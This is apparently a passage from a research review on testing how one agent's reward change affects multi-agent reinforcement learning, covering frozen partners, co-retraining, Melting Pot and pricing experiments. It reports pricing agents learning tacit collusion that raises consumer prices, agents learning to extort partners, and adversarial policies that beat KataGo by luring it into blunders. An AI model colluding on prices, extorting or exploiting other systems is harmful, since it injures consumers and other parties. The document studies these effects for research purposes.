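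*Beyond Human Intervention*, by Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), reports an experiment of this form, although its aim was to study pricing rather than attribution. A new pricing program learned to compete with an incumbent program whose policy stayed fixed. When the newcomer's reward counted only its own profit, it learned to exploit the incumbent. When the reward also gave weight to the incumbent's market share, the newcomer settled into a collusive outcome. The incumbent followed the same policy both times, so the newcomer's reward accounts for the difference.

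The design can also test whether a behaviour is a best response to these partners. If the control copy earns more than the original agent on the same reward and against the same partners, the original was not playing a best response. If the copy does not earn more, the result is harder to interpret, because a better policy may exist that the copy never found. Solving the equations above exactly removes this doubt when the game is small enough.

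The frozen design can't reveal changes in the partners' policies, because the experimenter has prevented them. The partners' actions may still change. A frozen rival that matches prices will charge less if agent 1 does, which could be mistaken for adaptation in the logs. A null result also doesn't mean that the new reward would have no effect in a group that learns. Suppose the designer who penalised agent 1's shots in Gathering freezes agent 2 while it is still firing constantly, and the penalised copy of agent 1 fires as often as the control copy. Then the penalty alone was not enough to stop the shooting with that frozen partner, but it could still lead to a series of adjustments that ends the shooting once agent 2 can learn.

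### Price cuts against frozen rivals

The most thorough tests of frozen policies concern programs that set prices. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two simulated firms learn prices by Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run value of each price in each situation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market and trained 1,024 pairs of programs. Each firm has a unit cost of 1, chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last pair of prices, so there are 225 possible situations. The trained pairs settled roughly two thirds of the way from the ordinary competitive price of about 1.47 to the monopoly price of about 1.93.

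Calvano and colleagues concluded that neither firm undercuts the other because the programs had learned to punish undercutting. They had switched off learning and forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs, with an average immediate gain of 0.035 and later losses of 0.208.

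A forced cut changes only one action, but a retrained agent could change its whole policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore computed each program's exact best response to its frozen rival, keeping the ordinary profit reward. The best response earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both programs doing so. The best response is an ideal version of the control copy, because it is what a perfect learner would do with the original reward. In almost every pair, such a learner would abandon the existing behaviour even with its reward unchanged.

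These figures look hard to reconcile with those of Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half of their sessions reached mutual best responses in the situations that actually arose, with an average forfeited payoff of 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the gap to how much each check lets the program change. As they understand the earlier check, it lets the program change its price once and then returns it to its old policy. The exact solution also allows different prices in every later period. A program may therefore be unable to profit from a single price cut but able to profit from a longer plan, because its old policy may set poor prices after the cut.

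That explanation depends on their reading of the earlier method. Training also differed, and when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4%. The gap remained, but ten programs are too few to say how large it is in general.

It is also doubtful that the rival's price cut is a punishment for cheating. Grondin and colleagues forced one program to raise its price, which should have suited its rival, but on average across 80 simulations the rival still cut its own price. In the larger replication, the same thing happened in 960 of 1,024 pairs. These results do not rule out punishment, because a rule for maintaining an agreed price could reasonably include punishing any departure from it, even an increase.

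The return to high prices is even weaker evidence. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two frozen policies lead from all 225 situations to the same resting prices or the same repeating cycle, so prices in those pairs would return after any disturbance. Even pairs of random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took nearly three times as long.

### Partners that would have adapted

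The 17.5% gain depends on the rival keeping the same policy while it loses money. A rival that was still learning might change its policy after a few bad periods. An effect measured against frozen partners can therefore include profits, wins or whole strategies that would disappear once the partners could respond.

Grondin and colleagues found an advantage to learning last even when neither agent was frozen. They let two pricing programs learn together but had one reduce its random exploration more slowly. The slower one earned more in the long run, which they attribute to its ability to keep learning after its rival had settled. In a separate test, they made the incumbent temporarily drop its price to just above the competitive level. The selfish newcomer quickly dropped its own price, then adjusted again when the incumbent returned to its old policy. Because the experimenters imposed the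 incumbent's change, the test shows how the newcomer responds to a partner but not how a learning incumbent would have reacted to being exploited.

Experiments with Go test what happens when the victims do learn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than people. The adversary won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied versions of KataGo that had trained against such attacks. Some withstood the known attacks but still lost to new adversaries trained against them.

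The Go results show that a strategy that works on frozen partners may fail once they have trained against it, so its success is weak evidence about a group that keeps learning. But this doesn't justify dismissing every such strategy as an artefact of freezing, because partners that adapt to one attack may remain vulnerable to the next.

The retrained agent can also become too specialised. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to run a simulated kitchen with a partner. Agents trained with a single fixed partner did worse with unfamiliar partners than those trained with many. A strategy learned with one frozen partner may likewise work poorly with another.

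### Situations the partners never learned to handle

A changed reward can lead agent 1 into states that rarely came up in the baseline run. The frozen partner's table or network still produces an action in those states, but training had little influence on which one.

Pricing programs show how this happens. They explore at random early in training, then less and less. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that as exploration fades, the programs visit only a narrow range of situations around their usual prices. The entries in their tables for other situations keep their starting values or are based on only a few samples. An exact best response can exploit those entries, and profit made that way partly reflects gaps in the rival's training.

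In the robot games, Gleave and colleagues tested this more directly by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did far better against the collapsing blocker, which had been winning largely because the runner saw it in a posture that ordinary opponents never adopted.

The control copy only partly solves this problem. If both copies lead the partner into unfamiliar situations equally often, much of the partner's resulting odd behavior may cancel in the comparison, but if only the new-reward copy does so, that behavior becomes part of the measured effect. The experimenter can check for this by counting how often each copy reaches situations that were rare in the baseline run. If the counts differ widely, the effect is real for these exact partners but a poor guide to what would happen with partners that have any experience of such situations.

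### Which version of the partner to freeze

A checkpoint is a version of a policy saved at some point in training. Agents that learn together often don't settle, and when they don't, the frozen-partner effect depends on when the experimenter saved the partners' checkpoints. If the partners had settled, any late checkpoint would work equally well.

Suppose two agents are again playing rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Agent 2's policy drifts in a cycle from always rock to always paper to always scissors, and the designer gives agent 1 a bonus of 1.5 for every rock it plays.

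| Agent 2 frozen at | Best response, old reward | Best response, new reward | Effect on how often agent 1 plays rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | Rock | +100 points |
| Paper | Scissors | Scissors | 0 |
| Scissors | Rock | Rock | 0 |

The same bonus can change agent 1's play completely or not at all, depending on the checkpoint. An experimenter can save several checkpoints at times fixed in advance, run both copies against each, and report the spread along with the average, which is 33 points here. Training against a random mixture of the checkpoints measures something different. If agent 1 can't tell which checkpoint it is facing, the bonus makes it always play rock, while a control copy has no reason to favour any move. If the control copy plays each move a third of the time, the effect is 67 points.

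In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) shows how the result of a frozen test can vary with training time. He trained pairs of neural-network pricing programs in 100 sessions and repeated the forced price cut at several checkpoints. The cut was unprofitable in 41% of tests after 10,000 steps (95% interval 35% to 49%), 29% after 30,000 (23% to 36%) and 36% after 50,000. The first two intervals barely overlap, and the rise from 29% to 36% could be chance. Frick also treats the two tests from each session as separate observations, which may make the intervals too narrow.

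An unprofitable price cut can also mean different things at different checkpoints. At 10,000 steps, prices were still close to the competitive level, so a firm had little to gain from undercutting. By 50,000 steps, some pairs were holding prices well above that level, and whether a cut was profitable depended on how the rival responded. An experimenter who compares checkpoints therefore needs to report what the partners were doing at each one, as well as whether the deviation was profitable.

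Separate baseline runs can differ as much as checkpoints within a run. Piche and colleagues trained models to cooperate and retaliate in eight runs, but two produced greedy models. Anyone who tested the new reward against a partner frozen from one of these runs, picked at random, would have had a one-in-four chance of getting a greedy partner.

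## What does retraining every agent show?

The co-retrained design shows how changing one agent's reward affects a group that keeps learning. The experimenter trains two sets of populations from scratch, with every agent learning throughout. In one set, every agent has its original reward. In the other, agent 1 has the new reward, while the partners' rewards, the environment, the learning algorithm and the amount of training stay the same. The experimenter then compares a behaviour, such as how often the agents fire at each other, across the two sets.

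The difference between the two sets' averages estimates the total effect, which includes the partners' adaptation. Each average is taken over random starting networks and chance events in training. The design doesn't need a control copy, because agent 1 starts as unskilled as its partners in both sets.

Retraining every agent shows what a reward change does under one training procedure, and the result may not carry over to another. Piche and colleagues trained language models on a game in which two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Their method takes the opponent's learning into account, and the models sometimes played stored earlier versions of themselves. These models averaged about 111 points per round. Without the stored opponents, the average was about 83, roughly what greedy players earn against each other. The rewards were the same in both cases, so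 a reward change could easily have a different effect under each procedure.

The total effect also doesn't show agent 1's own share of the change. In the fishery, co-retrained runs alone would have shown the 20-point rise in fining but not the +100 and −80 that add up to it.

### One changed agent among five

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five independent learners in two games about shared resources. They changed the rewards of some or all of the agents in a group, and all five learned at the same time.

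In the first game, Harvest, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth on each step is 5% with three or more apples within two squares, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. A patch picked bare therefore stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent that picks quickly does best in the short run, but the group does better if everyone leaves some apples behind.

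Every agent also has a fining beam. A successful fine takes 1 point from the agent that fires the beam and 50 from the target. Unlike the beam in Gathering, the fining beam doesn't remove the target from the game.

The new reward adapts a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. For agent $i$ in a group of $N$, the reward on each step becomes

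$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0).$$

Here $r_i$ is the ordinary reward, and $e_j$ is a fading total of agent $j$'s recent rewards. At each step, $e_j$ shrinks by a fixed proportion and then grows by whatever $j$ has just earned. Agents pick apples at different moments, so without the fading total an agent would appear to be behind whenever another agent picked one.

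The first penalty, with weight $\alpha_i$, applies when agent $i$ earns less than others. The second, with weight $\beta_i$, applies when it earns more. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the first to envy and the second to guilt. "Envy penalty" and "guilt penalty" are convenient names, but they don't imply that the program feels anything.

The envy penalty can make fining worthwhile. With five agents and $\alpha_i=5$, agent $i$ loses 1.25 points per step for every point by which another agent is ahead. If one rival is 8 points ahead, agent $i$ loses 10 points per step. Fining that rival takes 1 point from agent $i$ and slightly worsens its position relative to the others, but it puts the rival well behind. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that fines another only loses a point, unless the fine changes what others do later.

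When all five agents had the guilt penalty, results in Harvest improved slightly over the baseline. The envy penalty helped much more. Even when only one agent had it and the other four kept their original reward functions, the group ate more apples and the apples lasted longer.

The improvement is smaller when measured in total points than in apples, because fines destroy points. Each fine destroys 51 points in total, as much as the group gains from 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues report that fines consumed huge amounts of the group's earnings. The researchers also chose the penalty weights after trying a range of values, with their strongest results at $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$. The results therefore show what well-chosen penalties can do, and a weaker envy penalty might not have produced any policing.

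### Why the same change failed in Cleanup

The second game, Cleanup, also rewards agents for picking apples, but the apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river some distance away. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow, so someone has to clean the river before any agent can earn a reward. Agents that stay in the orchard while others clean do best individually. The agents have the same fining beam as in Harvest, plus a beam for cleaning.

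In Cleanup, the envy penalty brought no improvement. The guilt penalty worked well, but only when a large share of the group had it. In groups where all five agents had it, two of them regularly removed large amounts of waste.

The difference may depend on which agents had to learn something new. In Harvest, the agent with the envy penalty had to learn to fine, while the other four had to learn to pick less. Picking less takes no new skill, and agents are fined when and where they overharvest. The four agents' reward functions hadn't changed, but overharvesting now earned them less because the fifth agent fined them for it.

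In Cleanup, the other agents would have had to learn to leave the orchard and clean. A fine makes staying in the orchard less attractive without making cleaning more attractive, so an agent could respond by dodging the beam or waiting somewhere else.

When an agent with the guilt penalty is ahead, it can reduce the penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. But a single agent that cleans for four unchanged partners gives them no reason to help, since they can pick the apples without cleaning. Hughes and colleagues describe agents with this penalty as quite exploitable, which fits their finding that many agents needed the penalty.

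They support part of this explanation with a test of timing. When they delayed the envy penalty in Harvest, so that it no longer coincided with the other agents' overharvesting, effective policing did not develop. The test doesn't show how much of the extra apple supply came from the other four agents' restraint, because the fifth agent may also have picked differently.

### What frozen partners would have added

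Suppose the experimenter had frozen four partners from a baseline run of Harvest and trained the fifth agent among them with and without the envy penalty. The frozen agents would keep picking apples at the same rate unless their policies already reacted to the beam. Fining them wouldn't otherwise protect the apples, because a fine doesn't remove anyone from the game. If the explanation above is right, fining should increase a lot in the frozen test, but the apples should last only a little longer. The improvement in the co-retrained runs would then come almost entirely from the partners adapting.

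If the apples lasted longer among frozen partners, that would count against the explanation. The changed agent would have to be saving apples in some other way, perhaps by picking fewer itself. The prediction would be different with Gathering's beam, because knocking out a frozen agent stops it from picking for a while.

For Cleanup, a frozen test could help explain why nothing happened. The agent with the envy penalty may never have learned to fine, or it may have fined often without its partners learning to clean. Counting fines at the end of the co-retrained runs wouldn't tell these apart, because an agent may stop fining once its partners have learned to avoid being fined. If the agent fined often among frozen partners, its reward would be strong enough to produce policing, and researchers could then examine how the partners respond.

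In either test, the experimenter would also need to control what the agents can observe. Hughes and colleagues let agents see everyone's fading reward totals. The copy with the original reward should see them too, or else the two copies would differ in both reward and information.

### The Lucas critique

Economists face the same problem when a government changes a policy. The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas made in 1976, is that a model fitted to people's behaviour under an old policy can give bad predictions about a new one, because people adapt to the new policy. Assuming that people will behave as they did before is like changing one agent's reward and freezing its partners.

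Cheng's doctoral thesis, *Agent-based Models for Analyzing Strategic Adaptations to Government Regulation* (2020), tried to account for how agents adapt to new rules by using simulations to calculate the equilibria under those rules. It found that the Basel rules for banks were largely beneficial for financial stability once the simulated banks could adapt their strategies. Critics had called the rules too simple and even counterproductive.

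Adaptation can also make a rule look worse. Cheng found that letting firms trade emissions credits made it cheaper to reduce pollution, as regulators intended, but firms also used the trading to coordinate price increases, so consumers paid more. In a study of German loans, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* found that when regulators tied banks' capital requirements to estimated risk, banks systematically underreported risk, and those that stood to gain more underreported more.

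The parallel isn't exact, because a banking rule applies to many banks at once, whereas a reward intervention changes one agent's reward. Also, an equilibrium calculation finds strategies that would be stable if the players reached them, but it doesn't show that a particular learning algorithm would reach them.

### Changing several rewards at once

Other experiments give the members of a group different preferences. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set each agent's concern for others with an angle $\theta_i$. If $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents, agent $i$ learns from

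$$\hat r_i=r_i\cos\theta_i+\bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i.$$

At 0° the agent learns only from its own reward, at 45° it weighs its own reward and the others' average reward equally, and at 90° it learns only from the others' rewards. At a negative angle, it gains slightly when others lose.

The researchers trained groups of four agents, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, on two-player versions of three games: Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. For comparison, they trained groups whose agents all had the ordinary selfish reward. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds. Selfish agents within a group behaved much alike, while agents within a mixed group ranged from mostly uncooperative to mostly cooperative. A five-player game about eating mushrooms, with a fifth agent at 90°, gave a similar result.

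These results show that mixed rewards can produce mixed behaviour, but they don't show what any one reward contributed. Three of the four rewards differ from the selfish baseline, so an agent's behaviour may reflect its own angle, its partners' angles or both. But the agent at 0° has the same reward in the mixed and selfish groups, so a consistent difference in its behaviour would have to be due to its partners. Madhushani and colleagues were studying diversity and didn't use the comparison in this way.

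Their training method would complicate a test of one agent's reward. In each episode, an agent was equally likely to play with copies of itself or with other members of the group. In the episodes with copies, a new reward would also apply to the partner. To change only one player's reward, an experimenter would have to drop those episodes or train the two players as separate agents throughout.

### Language models

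Piche and colleagues also retrained language models with a new reward, but changed it for both players. In Trust-and-Split, the coin game described earlier, models that learned from their own rewards averaged 27.5 points per round against each other. Models that learned from the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9, close to the maximum. When the researchers paired these cooperative models with greedy ones after training, the cooperative models earned 17.5 and the greedy models 50.6. That pairing doesn't show what would happen if two players learned together, one from the summed reward and the other from its own. The greedy player might learn to exploit its partner more, or the cooperative player might learn to ask for more coins.

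Some language-model systems have no individual reward to change. *Avalon-M1* (2026), for example, trains every agent in a team on a single shared result. It notes that few other methods do this. Some of the others train only a planning agent and freeze the workers, while others estimate each agent's contribution. A system with separate estimates would suit a co-retrained test better, because an experimenter could change one agent's score and leave the others alone.

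Researchers have sometimes changed one language model's incentives while holding the other side fixed. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains a model to protect the interests of the person it acts for. Part of the reward depends on what another model can infer from its messages, but that other model is not trained. This is reasonable for teaching discretion, but it doesn't show what would happen if the other model learned to ask better questions.

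In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) varied a single model's share of a team payoff in a game with scripted partners. The model could keep a private reward of 0.35 or pay a cost to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never investigated when its share was just below the break-even point, investigated 69% of the time at that point, and always investigated just above it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 investigated in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it correctly identified which choice would earn it more. The scripts guaranteed that investigating would save the team, so the test isolates each model's response to its incentive. But neither the models nor their partners were learning, so the results can't predict what joint training with the same payoffs would produce.

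### Several stable outcomes under one reward

The main weakness of the co-retrained design is that groups with identical rewards can settle into different patterns of behaviour. A difference between one run with the old reward and one with the new reward may therefore be due only to which pattern each group happened to reach.

The Stag Hunt is the standard example. Two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Suppose each gets 2 points if they hunt together, a forager gets 1 whatever the other player does, and a lone hunter loses 2. The game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt and one where both forage. A selfish player should hunt only if its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt.

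*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies what happens if one player also cares about the other's reward. Suppose player 1's new reward is the average of both players' rewards. If only one player hunts, the hunter gets −2 and the other gets 1, so player 1's new reward is −0.5 whichever player hunted. Player 1 should then hunt if the chance that its partner will hunt is at least 37.5%.

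Both equilibria still exist, but hunting becomes easier to reach. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain this with a simple model in which each player starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses its best response, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner does. The outcomes below assume that starting beliefs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

| Result of the starting beliefs | Both players selfish | Player 1 weighs both rewards |
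|---|---|---|
| Both hunt from the start and continue | 6% | 16% |
| Both forage from the start and continue | 56% | 28% |
| Outcome depends on how quickly each belief changes | 38% | 56% |

A frozen-partner test would miss this effect if it used partners from settled runs. Under either reward, player 1 should forage against a frozen forager and hunt against a frozen hunter. The frozen-partner effect is therefore zero in both cases, and the total effect comes entirely from adaptation. If the experimenter froze a partner partway through training, when it was hunting half the time, the new reward would switch player 1 from always foraging to always hunting.

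Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of learning programs on the game. Making one player care about the other's reward raised the chance of joint hunting almost as much as making both players do so, though joint hunting still wasn't guaranteed. They point out that the partner must be able to learn to hunt. If it can't adapt enough, the player does better by staying selfish.

One agent's influence varied widely in larger games. With five players, changing the central agent's reward helped a great deal if the others interacted only with that agent. If everyone interacted with everyone else, a single agent had little influence. In a game where the player who made the least effort determined the whole group's success, even changing all five rewards didn't produce good coordination.

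The effect of changing one agent's reward also depended on what the players experienced during early exploration. In one two-player grid game, plants were worth more if the players waited for them to mature. Changing a single reward helped because one patient player made it easy for the other to discover that waiting earned more. In another game, a stag chased the nearest player, and both players had to step on it together to score. While exploring randomly, the chased player was likely to run into the stag alone and lose points, so it learned to avoid the stag even if it cared about its partner's reward. This is partly why changing one reward brought little benefit in that game.

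Runs with the same rewards and algorithm can end differently by chance. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained ten pairs of agents with inequity penalties on a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents became regular cleaners in two runs, only one did in seven, and neither did in one. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 23 have different outcomes. An experimenter who compared a single run under the old reward with a single run under a new one could therefore easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the reward.

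The average would also be misleading, because these ten runs averaged 1.1 cleaners and no run had that number. Counting how many runs reach each outcome shows the effect of a reward change more clearly, because the change may alter the odds of each outcome without altering how agents behave once they reach it.

Even when every run reaches the same kind of outcome, which agent takes which role may vary between runs. Wei and colleagues found that all ten selfish pairs ended with one cleaner and one free rider. Suppose a designer gives agent 1 a small bonus for cleaning, and it becomes the cleaner. If the two agents were otherwise identical, agent 1 would have become the cleaner in about half of all runs anyway, so a single run can't show whether the bonus made that more likely.

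Repeated runs can show whether a new reward changes how often groups reach each outcome. To test whether the old behaviour is still stable, the experimenter can take a whole group from the end of a baseline run, change agent 1's reward and let every agent continue learning. In the Stag Hunt example, a pair of settled foragers would keep foraging, because hunting alone is still a bad choice under the new reward. If newly trained groups nevertheless hunt more often, the reward has changed which outcome they reach without making foraging unstable.

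The experimenter can also run the test in reverse, by taking a pair that learned to hunt with the new reward, restoring player 1's selfish reward and continuing training. The pair should go on hunting, since 2 points are better than 1. The new reward may have helped the players start hunting together, but they no longer need it to continue.

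## What does a fixed population of partners show?

Frozen partners come from a baseline run, so a result with them may reflect the habits of one group. Co-retrained partners pose another problem because they end up different under the old and new rewards. A fixed population stays the same under both rewards, and its policies might come from unrelated training runs or be written by hand.

An experimenter can train new agents among these partners or only test finished agents with them.

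In fixed-population training, one new agent learns with the old reward and another learns with the new reward, with the same partners and for the same amount of time. Any difference between the two agents beyond chance comes from the reward. The effect of the reward measured this way is a controlled direct effect in Pearl's sense, so it holds for the chosen partners and may not hold for others.

In fixed-population testing, the agents have already finished training somewhere else, for example in the baseline and co-retrained populations. The experimenter switches off their learning, puts each one among the fixed partners and compares how they behave. Let $\mu(p)$ be the share of the population that has policy $p$, and let $B(\pi,p)$ be how often an agent with policy $\pi$ shows the behaviour of interest alongside such a partner. The test measures

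$$\sum_p \mu(p)\,\bigl[B(\pi_{\text{new}},p)-B(\pi_{\text{old}},p)\bigr].$$

The partners are the same in both terms, so the difference must come from the two agents' policies. But each agent trained with other partners, and its policy still reflects their influence.

In the fishery, the two results can differ widely. At equilibrium under the new reward, agent 1 fines 20% of the time with any partner, because it can't see whether the partner is overharvesting. Under the old reward, it never fines. Testing these two trained policies with any fixed partners therefore gives a difference of +20 points. This equals the total effect, even though the test partners can't adapt, because agent 2's adaptation during training has already shaped agent 1's policy. Training new agents among partners that always overharvest would instead give a difference of +100 points.

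### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a large collection of tests with fixed partners. Each test, or scenario, combines a game with a background population of ready-made partners. The agents under test are called the focal population. Researchers can train them in the game by any method and for any length of time, but never with the background agents, and no agent learns during the test.

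A scenario is in resident mode when focal agents outnumber background agents, and in visitor mode when they are the minority. The paper compares this to the situation of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be common or rare on the road. Resident mode mostly tests whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present, while visitor mode often tests whether a newcomer can pick up the conventions of an established group.

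Leibo and colleagues trained the background agents in advance with reinforcement learning, so they didn't have to design every test by hand. Combining an existing game with a new set of partners creates a new test. The first release had more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 250 across more than 50 games, including versions of Harvest and Cleanup.

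The main score is the average return of the $m$ focal agents in the scenario:

$$\bar R_{\text{focal}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}}\mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

The returns $R_i$ use the game's own rewards, so agents that learned with a bonus or penalty are scored on the same scale as agents that didn't. If two focal populations score differently in the same scenario, the background agents' learning can't be the reason.

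The score still doesn't show whether an agent's reward caused the difference, because Melting Pot evaluates the product of a whole training process. In one of the 2021 results, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own. The group reward may have led each agent to learn a more fragile strategy, or the agents may have had too little experience of selfish partners because they had trained only with others that shared the group reward. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train agents with each reward among the same fixed partners and then test both sets of agents.

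A score also doesn't show how an agent earned its points. In Harvest, an agent could get the same return by picking modestly from a healthy orchard or by stripping a poor one quickly. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the background agents' returns and how equally those returns are distributed. The background agents' returns can reveal harm to others that the focal agent's score doesn't show. For questions about one strategy, counting the behaviour itself is more direct.

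Anyone who adapts these tests to a change in one agent's reward has to control which agents fill the focal places. The Melting Pot 2.0 benchmarks draw focal players with replacement, so the same trained agent can fill several places at once. If that agent was trained with the new reward, several players then show the behavior learned from that reward. A scenario with a single focal place avoids this.

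### How the mixture changes the answer

Suppose some partners in the fishery's fixed population always overharvest and the rest never do. Agent 1 meets one at random and can't tell which kind it is. If a share $q$ of the population overharvests, each fine earns agent 1 an average of $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ under the new reward. Its best response is to fine everyone if more than half overharvest and no one if fewer than half do. Under the old reward, it never fines, whatever the mixture.

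The same reward change therefore raises fining by 100 points when 51% of partners overharvest but does not raise it when 49% do. A researcher who tested only one of these populations could call the new reward decisive or irrelevant, depending on which one they tested, and be correct about that population.

Much also depends on whether agent 1 can work out whom it has met. Suppose it plays ten rounds with each partner and remembers its rewards. It can fine once as a test. A reward of +1 reveals an overharvester, which it can go on fining, and a reward of −1 tells it to stop. Over $T$ rounds this plan earns

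$$(2q-1)+q(T-1)=q(T+1)-1,$$

which is better than never fining whenever $q$ is more than $1/(T+1)$. With ten rounds, the threshold falls from 50% to about 9%.

| Share of partners that overharvest | Fining rate with one round per partner | Fining rate with ten rounds and memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 28% |
| 40% | 0% | 46% |
| 60% | 100% | 64% |
| 90% | 100% | 91% |

Memory makes fining more common when overharvesters are a moderate-sized minority and less common when they are the majority. The old reward always gives 0%, so each figure in the last two columns is also the effect of the reward change.

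An experimenter with a real setting in mind can choose a mixture of partners that resembles it. Otherwise she can try several mixtures and report where the effect appears. If she is testing agents that have finished training, she should also report the results for each kind of partner, because an average fining rate of 50% could come from an agent that fines every partner half the time or from one that always fines some partners and never fines the rest.

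### Training with learners and static partners together

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, found that the mixture of training partners can determine whether selfish agents cooperate. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds per episode. In each round, both agents got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1.

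Each learning agent played half of its episodes against another learner and half against static opponents. A static opponent followed five fixed probabilities, each drawn at random between 0 and 1: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. No agent received a label identifying its opponent, so a learner had to infer whom it faced from the play so far, which its recurrent network could remember.

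Learners trained in this mixed pool came to cooperate with one another, both under a standard learning algorithm and under a new one that chooses actions using its predictions of the course of the game. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two separate experiments. In one, they removed the static opponents. In the other, they kept them but told each learner at the start of the episode whether it faced another learner or a static policy, and if a static policy, which one. The learners ended in mutual defection in both experiments.

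The researchers explain the cooperation through a sequence of further experiments:

1. They trained an agent only against static opponents. It learned to identify each opponent during the episode and move to a best response, without any change to its network's parameters.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, meaning that it steered the frozen agent towards cooperating while keeping the larger share of the gains.
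3. They let two extorting agents train against each other. Each one's pressure on the other pushed both towards cooperation.

On this account, random opponents teach an agent to adapt within an episode. That ability makes the agent worth influencing, and mutual influence leads to cooperation. An agent that already knows whom it faces does not need to adapt this way.

The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for some steps of the explanation. With the standard algorithm, the pairs in the third experiment moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into defection, depending on the random seed. When the researchers removed the static opponents for the new algorithm, they also changed the data on which its network had first trained, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of removing those opponents.

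The payoffs were the same throughout, so whether agents cooperated depended on their partners and on the information they had about those partners. A designer who added a bonus for cooperating might see almost no change in the mixed pool, where agents cooperate anyway, and a large change among learners that would otherwise defect. The mixed pool is not a fixed population, because half of each agent's episodes involve a partner that can adapt to the new reward. Training only against the static opponents, as in the first of the three experiments, would prevent this adaptation.

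### Strategies that belong to a pair

An agent sometimes stops showing a strategy as soon as it meets a new partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this with pricing programs like those Calvano and colleagues had studied. Two firms learned to set prices by Q-learning, choosing among 20 prices and remembering both firms' last prices. The researchers trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, from 1.0 to 1.7.

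They measured profits with a collusion index,

$$M=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^C-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit, $\pi^N$ the profit at the ordinary competitive equilibrium and $\pi^C$ the profit if the firms jointly charged the most profitable prices. An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means full collusion. By the end of training, the average index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level. A forced price cut had the same aftermath as in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues.

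Eschenbaum and colleagues next paired programs from different training sessions that had the same costs and differed only in their random seeds. Both programs kept their fixed policies. The index fell to about zero. Letting the programs play until prices settled again did not raise it, so unlucky starting prices alone did not explain the drop.

They also matched programs with rivals whose costs differed from their training rivals' costs, and the index fell by 72% on average. Collusion thus broke down more completely with a stranger that had the same costs than with many that had different ones, although the remaining profits in the unequal markets went mainly to the firm with lower costs. A change in the available profits doesn't explain the fall, because the researchers had designed demand so that the competitive and fully collusive profits were the same at every cost level.

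The programs could recover if they kept learning. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let them update their tables but not explore at random, profits were above the competitive level within the first 1,000 rounds and eventually returned to a fairly high level. In the markets with unequal costs, each firm ended up with between 65% and 88% of the possible gain over competitive profit. But settling again took a long time. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, and the researchers doubt a real firm could afford to learn in the market for that long.

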